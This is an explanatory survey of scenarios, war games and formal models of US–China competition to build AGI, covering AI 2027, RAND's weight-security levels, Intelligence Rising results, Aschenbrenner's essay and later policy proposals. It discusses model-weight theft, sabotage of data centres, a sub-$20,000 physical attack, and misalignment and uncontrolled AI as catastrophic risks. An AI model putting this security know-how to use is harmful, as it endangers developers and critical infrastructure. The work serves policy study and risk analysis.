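# Scenarios, war games and forecasts of US–China competition over advanced AI

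## What these scenarios and exercises are, and the terms they share

Since about 2020, researchers, think tanks and former employees of AI companies have written scenarios and run role-playing exercises about how the United States and China might compete to build the most powerful artificial intelligence. Most of these works concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of intellectual work. Many also consider superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every intellectual task. In some, the United States builds AGI first and guards it closely. In others, each government keeps the other's data centres under threat, or the two negotiate a slowdown. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that the geopolitics of AGI has been studied less rigorously than the technology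 itself.

### Five kinds of work

A predictive scenario describes, step by step, the future its authors think most likely, and it should make claims specific enough for others to check later. The best known is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, whose stated goal is "predictive accuracy". A warning describes a future its author hopes to prevent, and is meant to prompt action. A recommendation written as a story shows a policy at work month by month, so that readers can see which steps depend on which others. One example is *AI 2040* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. It describes what the group thinks should happen, though they also think it plausible enough to aim for.

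Forecasts, warnings and recommendations have to be judged differently against later events. If a forecast says that someone will steal a leading model by a certain date and no one does, the forecast was wrong. If a warning described the same theft, the lack of one might mean that the warning worked. It is almost no evidence for or against a recommendation, unless it shows that some step in the plan can't be taken.

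In a tabletop exercise, or war game, people play governments or companies and decide how to act in an invented crisis. The exercise is meant to give them practice and to identify decisions nobody has prepared for. RAND, an American research organisation, runs a series called "Day After AGI" in which players act as the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the president. Rich Girven of RAND describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". Repeating a game also lets organisers look for patterns across groups of players. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) does this with 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising. Games can also shape written scenarios. About 25 tabletop exercises informed *AI 2027*, so when a game and a scenario agree, the agreement may be weaker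 evidence than it seems.

A formal model reduces the rivalry to a few quantities and derives what a rational government would do. It should specify the conditions under which its conclusions hold, which narrative scenarios and war games tend to leave unstated.

### Why the rivalry bears on the danger

Nearly all of these works treat the relationship between the two countries as a cause of AI risk in its own right. Testing a new model for dangerous behaviour takes time, and a developer that believes a rival is a few weeks behind has a reason to test less. Testing should catch problems such as misalignment, where an AI system has goals its developers did not intend. A government that expects to lose may also sabotage the leader's data centres, or go to war, while it still can. Both governments may want to slow down but fail to agree to do so because neither trusts the other to comply. *The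 Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether the worst risks lie in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI, when no one can be sure how close a rival is.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a game between two identical countries. Each chooses a baseline or accelerated pace without knowing the other's choice, and acceleration takes resources away from risk mitigation. The country that gets AGI first receives a reward *A*, and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents catastrophes such as an uncontrolled system or a new weapon. Two countries at the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the slower country wins with probability *x*, which is less than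 one half. Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected reward by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), and the outcome depends on whether that gain exceeds *c*.

As an invented example, suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so that the gain from accelerating alone is 16. If *c* is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 66, against 60 if both are cautious. If its rival accelerates, it expects 50 by accelerating too and 34 by holding back. Acceleration is the better choice either way, so both countries accelerate and each ends up with 50, although joint caution would have given them 60. This is the prisoner's dilemma of the title. If *c* is 20 instead, accelerating alone brings only 56, less than the 60 from joint caution, so joint caution becomes stable. Joint acceleration is also stable, because a country whose rival accelerates gets 40 by accelerating too and 24 by holding back.

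In both versions, a country will race if it expects its rival to race. These papers therefore emphasize verification, meaning ways for each party to an agreement to check that the other is keeping it. Even if both governments think racing is a mistake, each needs a way to show the other that it has stopped.

Part of this result comes from the simplifying assumption that one reckless country is enough to cause the full harm. A second adds no danger, so once one country is reckless, the other cannot reduce the danger by holding back. Abraham and colleagues list this among the model's limits, along with the assumption that both countries see the same risks and rewards. If the danger grew with each additional racer, restraint would be worth more, even against a rival that had not stopped. The model also cannot be used to estimate how large *c* is, or how much better it is to come first than second.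 Much of the disagreement between the scenarios is about those two numbers, though few scenario writers put it that way.

Repeating the game can make cooperation easier or harder, depending on what else the model includes. When Abraham and colleagues let countries invest over many rounds, any of which could produce AGI, cooperation gets easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and the cautious pace brings greater benefits in the meantime. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also from RAND, models the two countries with sabotage as a possible policy. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, yet mutual sabotage is the dominant outcome, and both repetition and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds risks that the two countries share, such as misuse and misalignment.

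People in exercises divide along similar lines. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) found that in one RAND crisis exercise, players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to counter its progress or speed up America's, while those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Their advice also depended on what they took "AGI" to mean, which is one reason to define terms before comparing scenarios and exercises.

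### What a thief can take

A trained AI model is a very large file of learned numbers, called weights. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model. Weight theft means copying the file without permission. It is attractive because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) cited a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4, against less than half a cent to produce a thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) with a finished model. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The stolen copy also comes without the owner's restrictions on use.

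Algorithmic secrets, which RAND's researchers call "algorithmic insights", are knowledge of how to train better models. They can sit in code, documents or an engineer's memory, and some are small enough to pass on in a conversation. They are also very valuable. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, close to a threefold gain in efficiency each year.

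Stolen weights are useful immediately, but they are only one model, and a newer one will overtake it. A stolen training method takes longer to help, but it can improve every model the thief builds afterwards if the thief has the engineers, data and compute (the chips and computing time available for training and running AI) to use it. For this reason, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard some insights as more valuable than any single model. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them.

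Another route is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A customer who can query the stronger model may be able to do this without breaking in anywhere. The resulting model is an imperfect copy, and estimates of how far behind the follower is depend a good deal on how much of the original's ability the copy captures.

### How a lead grows or disappears

In these works, a lead is the time, in months or years, that the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability. It can change quickly once AI begins to do AI research. The usual measure of AI's contribution to that research is the progress multiplier, which is how many times faster research on algorithms goes with AI than without it. With a multiplier of 1.5, a company makes as much progress in a week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

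The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms. In *AI 2027*, algorithms account for about half of current AI progress and growing compute for the rest. If the two contributions add, a multiplier of 4 makes overall progress 2.5 times as fast. Suppose the leader has that multiplier and a six-month lead, while the follower has no multiplier and adds compute at the same rate. The lead then grows by a month and a half every month and doubles in four months.

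This is why theft is so important to the plot of some scenarios. A follower that steals the weights of a model capable of AI research catches up in capability and also gets the tool the leader was using to pull ahead. It still needs compute to run many copies, so a country with a small share of the world's chips would gain less from the same weights.

An intelligence explosion is rapid growth in AI capability that comes from AI systems doing AI research. A high multiplier does not guarantee that this growth will last. At a multiplier of 100, ten years of ordinary research would take about 36 days, and researchers would then run into whatever limits they would otherwise have met after ten years. How much progress remains before those limits is a guess, and it is among the least certain inputs to any of the longer scenarios.

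### RAND's five security levels

Scenario writers commonly describe a developer's defences on a scale that RAND introduced in 2024. Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to a class of attacker, which RAND defined by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | What one operation has behind it |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
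| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic attempt | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with less money and real access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover |
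| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure |

A company gets much of SL1 by using modern cloud services and ordinary password rules. SL2 is industry best practice with no gaps, but it does not cover employees who turn against the company. At SL3 the developer cuts the number of people who can touch the weights and makes them work through software that resists copying. At SL4 the developer relies on hardware instead of ordinary software at critical points, using it to limit how fast data can leave. Because the weights file runs to terabytes, a slow exit gives defenders time to notice. At SL5 the weights sit behind eight independent layers of defence, on a network that is completely isolated except when the model is serving users.

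RAND defines the top level, SL5, cautiously, as a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations, and in 2024 it judged that no one could yet build one. Some of the necessary measures might take five years, probably with help from national security agencies. An author who puts AGI before 2029 therefore has to assume either that a determined state could steal it or that someone ran a crash security programme. The experts RAND interviewed also disagreed widely. Some thought SL3 measures would keep out every attacker, and others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Treating SL4 as a firm barrier in a scenario therefore assumes more certainty than the people who helped define it had.

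The original scale covers only weights. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues added five parallel levels for algorithmic insights, meant to stop the same classes of attacker. The upper levels place heavier demands on researchers, including isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel and on who may talk to whom. A developer that protects its ideas this well will probably do research more slowly, and so may lose part of its lead.

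### Four questions

The works differ most in their answers to four questions.

Scenarios differ in whether China steals model weights, secrets, both or neither. The effect of a theft depends on whether China has enough compute to use what it took, and on whether the victim notices and retaliates.

*How large is the lead?* A leader that is two years ahead can stop for six months of safety testing and still be ahead, but one that is two months ahead can't unless the follower stops too. Many apparent disagreements of principle between recommendations come from different assumptions about the size of the lead and whether it will grow or shrink.

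One side might attack in response to a theft, a rival's approach to superintelligence, or a national AGI project (a government-led programme to build AGI, often compared to the Manhattan Project). Some authors expect the threat of attack to keep the peace. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is the idea that states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it. This deterrence requires each government to see the other's progress clearly enough to know when to act, and to believe that sabotage would work.

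*Who could make an agreement, and how would it be checked?* Companies can promise to slow down, but only governments can bind every developer in a country, and some of the works express doubt that even governments would manage it. Inspectors would then have to find covert projects, meaning AI development hidden from the other parties. The size at which a covert project becomes dangerous depends on algorithms as well as chips. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, a hidden data centre that is harmless when the parties sign could, two years later, do work that would have required one eight times its size at signing.

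## 2020 to 2024: Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game of the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and their technology companies while AI advances quickly. It began in July 2017, when Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) tried a role-play at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute with two researchers there, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page. That first role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising* page.

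For the next two years the game had almost no rules. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) describes more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. Players chose their own roles and could attempt anything, and a facilitator decided what happened. One game, with three players as the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, ended in 2035 with American-style news reports that someone had built AGI. Sources' confidence that it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%, unemployment stood at 17.1%, and China was preparing a small city on Mars. Players enjoyed these sessions, but Avin and colleagues found them too varied to compare.

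They therefore wrote rules at a five-day workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019. The first structured version had eight players, two each for the American government, the Chinese government, Alphabet and Tencent. The team built an online version in 2020 because of the pandemic, and kept its rules when they returned to meeting in person in 2022.

### How a session works

The four teams, two governments and two companies, usually have two or three people each. Each team has scores for hard power (mostly military), soft power (influence), cyber power and budget. It also has a stock of "AI talent", which in this version stands for researchers, data and compute together. All the teams share a global stability score, which starts at 7 out of 10.

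A round takes about half an hour and represents two years. The teams negotiate, then each commits to two policy actions, at least one of them public, without knowing what the others have chosen. An action can be almost anything, from a visa reform to a naval blockade, and the facilitator decides its effect with six-sided dice, counting a five or six as a success. Sessions run for four to six rounds, according to Intelligence Rising's player briefing, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*.

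Every round, each team must also assign all its talent to research or to products. In the 2019 version, each unit of talent on a project earned one die. At the odds in the later briefing, one unit has a one-in-three chance of a success, and three units have about a 70% chance of at least one success.

Research follows a technology tree with two branches, one for language and models of the world and the other for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each branch has several levels, and a team must finish earlier work before starting later work. On the first level of the language branch, a general language model gives a team one extra unit of talent. The team can then turn it into a text-completion product, worth a point of budget, or automated propaganda, worth a point of soft power. New applications can also create harmful side effects, which the designers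 call concerns, that lower stability unless somebody spends effort on them.

The fourth and highest level has two technologies, either of which the designers call radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in the game means an agent that pursues goals. The other is comprehensive AI services, researcher Eric Drexler's idea of many specialised systems that together provide the same abilities. A team wins if it builds either one safely, or if it keeps any of its four scores three points above the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if stability falls to zero or if anyone builds radically transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

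Several teams often finish their systems on the last turn. The facilitator rolls separately for the safety of each system, and one failure is enough to ruin the ending. This differs from the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which a second reckless country adds no danger. If each system had a 70% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the chance that two systems were both safe would be only 49%. Under the game's rules, then, a team that holds back makes everyone safer even if its rival carries on.

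### A composite game

Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied 43 sessions. They don't narrate any session in full, but they list sample actions for each pattern they saw, and these can be put in order to make a plausible game. Alphabet stands in here for whichever American company was playing.

On the first turn everyone recruits. Alphabet opens research hubs in Europe and Africa, the American government offers more visas to AI researchers, and Tencent sets up scholarships and advertises for staff in its video games. The American players spend much of the turn trying to persuade Alphabet to adopt a joint strategy. The Chinese government and Tencent players have already moved to the same table, although the facilitator introduced them as separate teams. China's secret action is a cyber operation to watch Alphabet's research and copy what it can.

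By the second turn, the companies are working towards automating many jobs, while the government players are still busy with misinformation, data rules and autonomous weapons. The American government asks Alphabet to develop such weapons, and the Alphabet players argue about it before agreeing in return for resources. The facilitator then settles a presidential election with a dice roll that accounts for unemployment and foreign interference. The new president drops some of the previous president's commitments.

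China blockades Taiwan's chip exports on the third turn. Research at Alphabet slows, the United States responds, and stability falls even though the two governments contain the crisis. China nationalises Tencent. The American government can't easily do the same to Alphabet, so it forms a public-private partnership instead. By the fourth turn, stability is at 2 or 3.

With transformative AI now close, the two governments negotiate a treaty to slow down. The facilitator secretly asks each party whether it will comply. Alphabet signs but secretly continues its project. Chinese spies find out, and China and Tencent launch a cyber operation to stop the project or copy it. The operation succeeds, so two projects are now about to finish. Both companies rush talent into the safety research they had put off. The facilitator asks whether either wants to delay. Both decline, and two dice rolls decide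 the game.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran these games for almost 200 hours in total between September 2020 and July 2024. Each then listed the patterns he remembered, and Alexander Saeri, who had not run any of the games, led a session in which they grouped their answers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues first released the results in October 2024 and published them in the journal *Futures* in 2025. They mostly used words rather than numbers to describe how often patterns occurred.

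| Event | How often the facilitators saw it |
|---|---|
| Companies race one another when all research is public | Almost always |
| Someone steals model weights or algorithmic secrets | Among the most common events in all games |
| Governments race through companies they support | Most games |
| Governments race each other directly, often after nationalising companies | A large minority |
| China invades to seize Taiwan's chip factories | Around a third of the most recent games |
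| The side that is behind attacks the leader | "Quite a few" games |
| Someone uses nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Governments agree to slow down or build transformative AI jointly | A few games, usually with at least one defection |
| A team delays a finished system because of imminent safety concerns | Never, although facilitators offered the choice in almost all games |

Company players spent a lot of time telling both governments how much safety mattered, but they put most of their own talent into basic research. They either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. No team held back a finished system, but players sometimes paused development before anyone reached the top of the technology tree, when they had less to give up. Games with such a pause frequently ended better.

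**Espionage and cyberattack.** Early in a game, teams hacked one another to steal research or sabotage it. Some used older methods, such as bribing Chinese nationals at Western companies for secrets. Theft mattered most near the end, when surprisingly often one bloc led in AI and the other in cyber power. The bloc with more cyber power could then take what the other had built, sometimes even after a government and its companies had pooled their defences. Victims were often unprepared and lost a lead they had spent the whole game building.

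The rules probably exaggerate this effect. The talent score combines researchers, data and compute, so the rules don't specifically limit a thief who is short of chips. They also don't distinguish between stealing a finished model and stealing training methods. The frequency of theft in the game shows that players thought it worth attempting, but it is much weaker evidence of how far theft would help a real country with too few chips.

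In the games, fear of what a rival would do with transformative AI led the weaker side to attack, often when the leader was about to deploy it. Without an agreement on how the winner would treat other states, players saw a rival's success as a threat to their country's survival. China was more likely to attack when two American companies were racing each other and neglecting safety. War never improved the outcome of a game. It destroyed data centres and safety research, killed or scattered researchers, and gave the survivors a reason to deploy quickly.

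Crises over Taiwan were common but rarely decided the game, because losing Taiwan's chips slowed AI development without stopping it. The facilitators also noticed that building up military forces could be less destabilising than building up cyber power. They suggest this was because teams could often hide a cyber build-up, while everyone could see a military one.

**Nationalisation.** China took over its companies easily, often after coordinating with them from the start. The United States usually waited until late in the game, then formed partnerships in which the company kept the final decision on deployment and the government supplied military protection. American companies deceived their government more often than Chinese companies did theirs. Gruetzemacher and colleagues conclude that nationalisation, especially alongside an international agreement, gave the best chance of a good outcome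 because it left fewer parties to coordinate.

The two governments often began serious negotiations only near the end of the game, under time pressure, and these talks usually failed. When they did sign a hurried agreement, it often collapsed into cyberattacks or fighting within minutes. The best results came from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and agreeing on strict verification. Avin and colleagues had similarly noticed in 2019 that cooperation on safety was easier if it started early, or if players saw a common threat such as a dangerous technology close to completion.

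In the game, a change of president from a Democrat to a Republican tended to undo American commitments. Six weeks after Donald Trump returned to office, Gruetzemacher said in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that races in the game were very sensitive to changes of power in Washington, and added, "that's exactly what we're seeing right now". The comparison rests on one real case and the judgement of one of the game's designers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that even American players had trouble switching convincingly between presidents of different parties.

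Running the game made the facilitators much more worried about a war over AI and more willing to accept China winning the race, especially under an agreement that protected the autonomy of Western states. This was partly because players acting as China tended to take safety seriously, at least as seriously as those acting as the United States. But of the 43 games, 21 were for groups in Britain and seven for groups in the United States, and none of the other listed locations is in China. The games therefore provide evidence about how mostly Western players imagine the Chinese government, and very little about how it would behave. The argument for an autonomy agreement is stronger, because it requires only that a government losing the race would fear for its survival, which is plausible for either country.

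### Which findings come from the rules

The designers built some of these results into the game. They say they set it up so that companies would race ahead and create new problems unless governments acted early. They also made AI progress faster than their own median forecasts. Under those conditions, a government that gets two policy actions every two years will look slow, whoever is playing it. But the designers found that real progress up to 2024 had been closer to the game's pace than they expected, so the game may have exaggerated the speed less than they intended.

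The facilitators' rulings also partly explain the contrast between Chinese and American nationalisation. When American players tried to take over a company, they had to pass extra checks representing opposition in Congress or a lawsuit. Such obstacles are realistic, but because the facilitators imposed them, the game isn't evidence that they exist. Similarly, teams hoarded cyber and military power partly because a three-point advantage would win the game, and lied partly because the rules allowed them a secret action each round.

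Racing is harder to attribute to the game's rules alone. The rules do encourage teams to advance up the technology tree, because early research brings more talent, which makes later research more likely to succeed. But the designers formalized the winning conditions only after the first tabletop version. Avin and colleagues had already found in 2019 that players in almost all games put all the resources they could into more advanced technology, even when the benefit was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. The desire to win under the later rules therefore can't fully explain the racing. However, the 2019 result came from a small number of games, run by some of the same people.

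The players' refusal to delay a finished system is the most striking result, because the facilitators put the choice to them directly and many already knew about the risks. It is weaker evidence about real companies, though, because a session has to end after a few hours. A team that delays on the last turn gives up its chance of winning and never gets to deploy a safer system later, whereas a real company could survive a six-month wait. The short horizon may also explain some of the late treaty-breaking, since a player who cheats in the last ten minutes has no future reputation to lose.

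Some behaviour clearly came from the players, such as the Chinese government and company teams choosing to work as a single team. In almost every game, someone also advocated for safety. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wonder whether this reflected players' own beliefs or a cynical attempt to gain soft power.

At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The facilitators think this made play more realistic, but players may also have acted out ideas already common in their field. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2024) that the game shows something everyone in AI policy knows, namely that a good outcome needs more coordination than current incentives produce. If he is right, the game may be a good way to teach this lesson, but games among players who already believed it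 are weak evidence that it is true.

### The evidence behind the patterns

Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit most of these problems. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and wrote the paper. They are similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they exchanged lessons between games, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent observers. After each game, a facilitator was supposed to fill in a form recording the main events and rating the presence of eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats. They did this for only 17 of the 43 games. For the rest they relied on memory, helped in some cases by a report written for the client.

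This makes the common patterns more believable than the comparisons. Three people who ran 43 games are probably right that theft was frequent and that nobody delayed deployment. But a few memorable games could have misled them into thinking that Chinese players were more responsible than American ones, or that one kind of arms build-up was more dangerous than another.

Players were mostly young, educated, relatively affluent people from Europe and North America. The game also included a narrow range of actors. Start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, although by 2024 they were producing many of the best systems, and OpenAI was represented indirectly, through Microsoft's investment in it. Gruetzemacher and colleagues call for other teams to run their own games and compare results, and RAND's later exercises provide one such comparison.

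### Later versions

A British charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay, now runs the game. Open Charities, a site with data from the charity register, lists the charity's income as about £306,000 in the year to April 2025. CSER describes five versions of the game, including a board game and a free-form exercise for senior decision-makers. A 2026 documentary is also called *Intelligence Rising*, but the British Council's page on the film credits its wargame to the AI entrepreneur Marc Warner.

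Axios reported that by March 2025 the company teams could include OpenAI or the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. A full game took four to five hours. Gruetzemacher said that attempts at a much shorter version had failed and that he hoped to run the game for Trump administration officials.

Two changes to the rules could affect the findings. At a player's request, the designers created a separate mechanism for compute. Depending on how it works, stolen research might now be worth less to a team without enough chips. In 2023 they also added a "policy tree", based on newer research on governing advanced AI, which might help government players who had struggled to think of useful regulations. If governments still reacted too late with those options available, a lack of ideas would be a less likely cause. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded all games with the policy tree from their analysis, so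 their study can't test this.

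## 2024 to 2025: Essays for and against a US government AGI project

In Intelligence Rising, American players usually waited until late in the game to bring AI companies under government direction. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would do this by 2027 or 2028, and argued that there was no better option. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher at OpenAI, and his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) lists him as the founder of an investment firm focused on AGI. His book-length essay reaches its conclusions about a government project through a chain of premises, and most of the later debate is about whether those premises are consistent with each other.

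### From AGI by 2027 to superintelligence

Aschenbrenner's forecast extends two trends. He estimates that the physical computing used to train leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year, and that better algorithms contributed about as much again to what he calls "effective compute". He says this growth took models from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Four more years at those rates would multiply effective compute by 10,000, but his own figure is about 100,000, which requires somewhat faster growth. He also expects gains from "unhobbling", meaning tools and training that turn a chatbot into an agent that can work by itself. On this basis he thought it "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

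Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, replied two months later that Aschenbrenner's timetable rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found in May 2026 that most of the essay's predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true, had gained support or were on course. The essay's deadline for AGI has not yet passed.

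The next premise is an intelligence explosion. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the essay's second chapter, Aschenbrenner estimates that companies could soon run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and that these could do ten years of algorithmic research in one. He doesn't predict a larger speed-up because they would have to share a limited supply of chips for experiments. He thinks they would use those chips about ten times as well as human researchers do, mainly by avoiding bugs and predicting which experiments were worth running. Colleagues at AI companies told him that fewer mistakes alone could save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects. He also acknowledges that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate, which could delay the tenfold speed-up until 2028.

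The figure of 10 is therefore an informed guess, and the value of a small lead depends heavily on it. If algorithms account for half of AI progress, a multiplier of 10 makes overall progress about 5.5 times as fast. A country two months behind would need two months to reach the point where its rival's explosion began, and in that time the rival would make 11 months of ordinary progress. With a multiplier of 2, the rival would make only three months' worth.

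### Why he thinks companies can't keep China out

In *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says American AI companies protected their work about as well as ordinary start-ups did. He worries most that China will steal the weights of a model that can do AI research just before an intelligence explosion, and use them to start an explosion of its own.

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner thought protecting algorithmic secrets was more urgent than protecting model weights, because companies were already developing the methods they would use to build AGI. He thought a few years of progress on these methods might be as useful as having 10 to 100 times as much compute. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips raised the cost of compute for Chinese companies perhaps threefold. He predicted that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

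He thought China could supply everything else. He estimated that Huawei's AI chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, which a determined government could afford. Over the previous decade, China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He did not think Chinese leaders had yet grasped the importance of AGI, so American companies had a little time to improve their defences.

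The essay's case for government involvement begins with the risk that China will steal model weights. An unnamed security expert told Aschenbrenner that even after a crash programme by a private company, China could probably still steal the weights if that were its top priority. The expert said that reducing China's chance of success below 10% would require something close to a government project. This is one person's estimate, but it fits RAND's view that the highest level of security would probably require help from national security agencies.

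In response to the objection that strict security slows research, he argues that it is better to progress at 90% of full speed and keep the advantage than to go faster and lose all of it. This comparison favours his side because it assumes that strict security slows a company by only about a tenth and that without it everything leaks at once.

### A two-year lead, and terms for China at the end

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. His example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition defeated the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks and destroying more than 3,000. He attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could have the same effect, because AI would compress a century of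 military research into less than a decade. He expects the advantage to extend to nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, small drones could disable missiles before launch, and robot-run factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile that remained.

He also wants the United States to have a lead for safety reasons, because it might need to pause for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or move much of its compute from making models more capable to making them controllable. He thinks a two-year lead would allow this, while a two-month lead would leave "no margin at all for safety".

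A lead could therefore be long enough to win a war but too short to build superintelligence safely. If a lead of only months might be decisive, as Aschenbrenner thinks possible, a government two months ahead has a strong military reason to continue and no time to check what it is building. His plan works only if the government's lead is much longer than it needs to win.

He calls an early treaty on safety "fanciful". He argues that by the time both governments take AI seriously enough to fear losing control of it, they will also understand how much they could gain by breaking an agreement. He contrasts this with arms control in the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by secretly building a few more. In AI, a government that cheated for a few months might gain an overwhelming advantage.

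So he puts the negotiations at the end, once it is clear that the United States will win decisively. The United States then offers China a share of the peaceful benefits and promises not to interfere in its affairs. In return, China accepts safety rules and gives up its own superintelligence project. He expects China to agree because it will know that it can't win.

This offer to China is the weakest step in the essay. China will have the most reason to attack when it learns that it is certain to lose. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that there will be a big incentive to disable a rival's computing clusters before its advantage becomes permanent, and he hopes the offer will remove that incentive. But he doesn't explain why Chinese leaders should trust an offer from a country that will soon be able to break any promise without punishment.

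### What the government project would look like

Aschenbrenner expects officials to become frightened in 2026 or 2027, perhaps after a demonstration of AI-designed weapons or the discovery of Chinese spies in the AI companies. In *The Project*, he imagines the companies agreeing, more or less voluntarily, to merge their efforts, Congress spending trillions of dollars on chips and power, and a few hundred leading researchers moving to a secure site. He doesn't think this requires nationalisation. The companies might work with the Pentagon much as aircraft makers such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

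One argument for the project is security, and another is that superintelligence would be too powerful a weapon to leave under a chief executive's command, whereas courts, laws and elected officials already constrain the armed forces. A single project could also delay a dangerous training run on its own, while competing companies would all have to agree to the delay. Under the proposal, Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries would join an inner coalition, and other states would receive civilian benefits if they accepted limits.

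He is not confident that the government would do any of this well. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months to get just $6,000 in initial funding for the research that led to the atomic bomb. He says his main claim is that the project will happen, whether or not anyone likes it.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply from July 2024, rejects that distinction between predicting and recommending. It argues that an influential essay telling Americans that a race is inevitable makes the race more likely, partly by presenting a danger to all of humanity as a matter of national defence. The objection is plausible but hard to test, because American officials had other reasons to compete with China. It doesn't show that any of Aschenbrenner's premises is false, but it does mean that a later move towards a national project would be poor evidence that he had foreseen something unavoidable.

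### The Commission's recommendation

Five months after the essay, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, officially proposed such a project. The first of the 32 recommendations it published on 19 November 2024 was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The Washington Times (2024) noted that the proposal was modelled on the secret wartime programme that built the first nuclear bomb.

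The Commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thought and would "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The second half is closer to what other writers call superintelligence. According to the news report *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, the Commission emphasised partnerships between government and companies but gave no specific investment strategies.

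The recommendation does not bind Congress, but it mattered because an official body had adopted the language of a race to AGI. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo addressed to the president, also urged "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project.

### Gladstone AI's investigation

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, April 2025) is the most detailed attempt to work out what a government project would require. Harris and Harris spent a year on it for the firm Gladstone AI and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers, AI researchers and data centre builders. They largely agree with Aschenbrenner about the stakes but are more pessimistic about security. They think Chinese intelligence has almost certainly already penetrated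 every leading American AI company, so the United States has no lead until it secures them. One researcher told them that people at his company joked that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything.

In November 2024 they toured a data centre with former special forces operators. One operator described an attack costing less than $20,000 that would destroy a key component. The security chief thought repairs to the facility, which was worth about $2 billion, would take at least six months. Protection against that attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars.

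Other weaknesses would take years to fix. Most electrical substations contain parts made in China that someone could use for sabotage. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes about 70% of the chips that monitor servers. These chips have privileged access to the server and keep running when it is off. China could also delay deliveries of the transformers and generators that American data centres need, and blame high demand.

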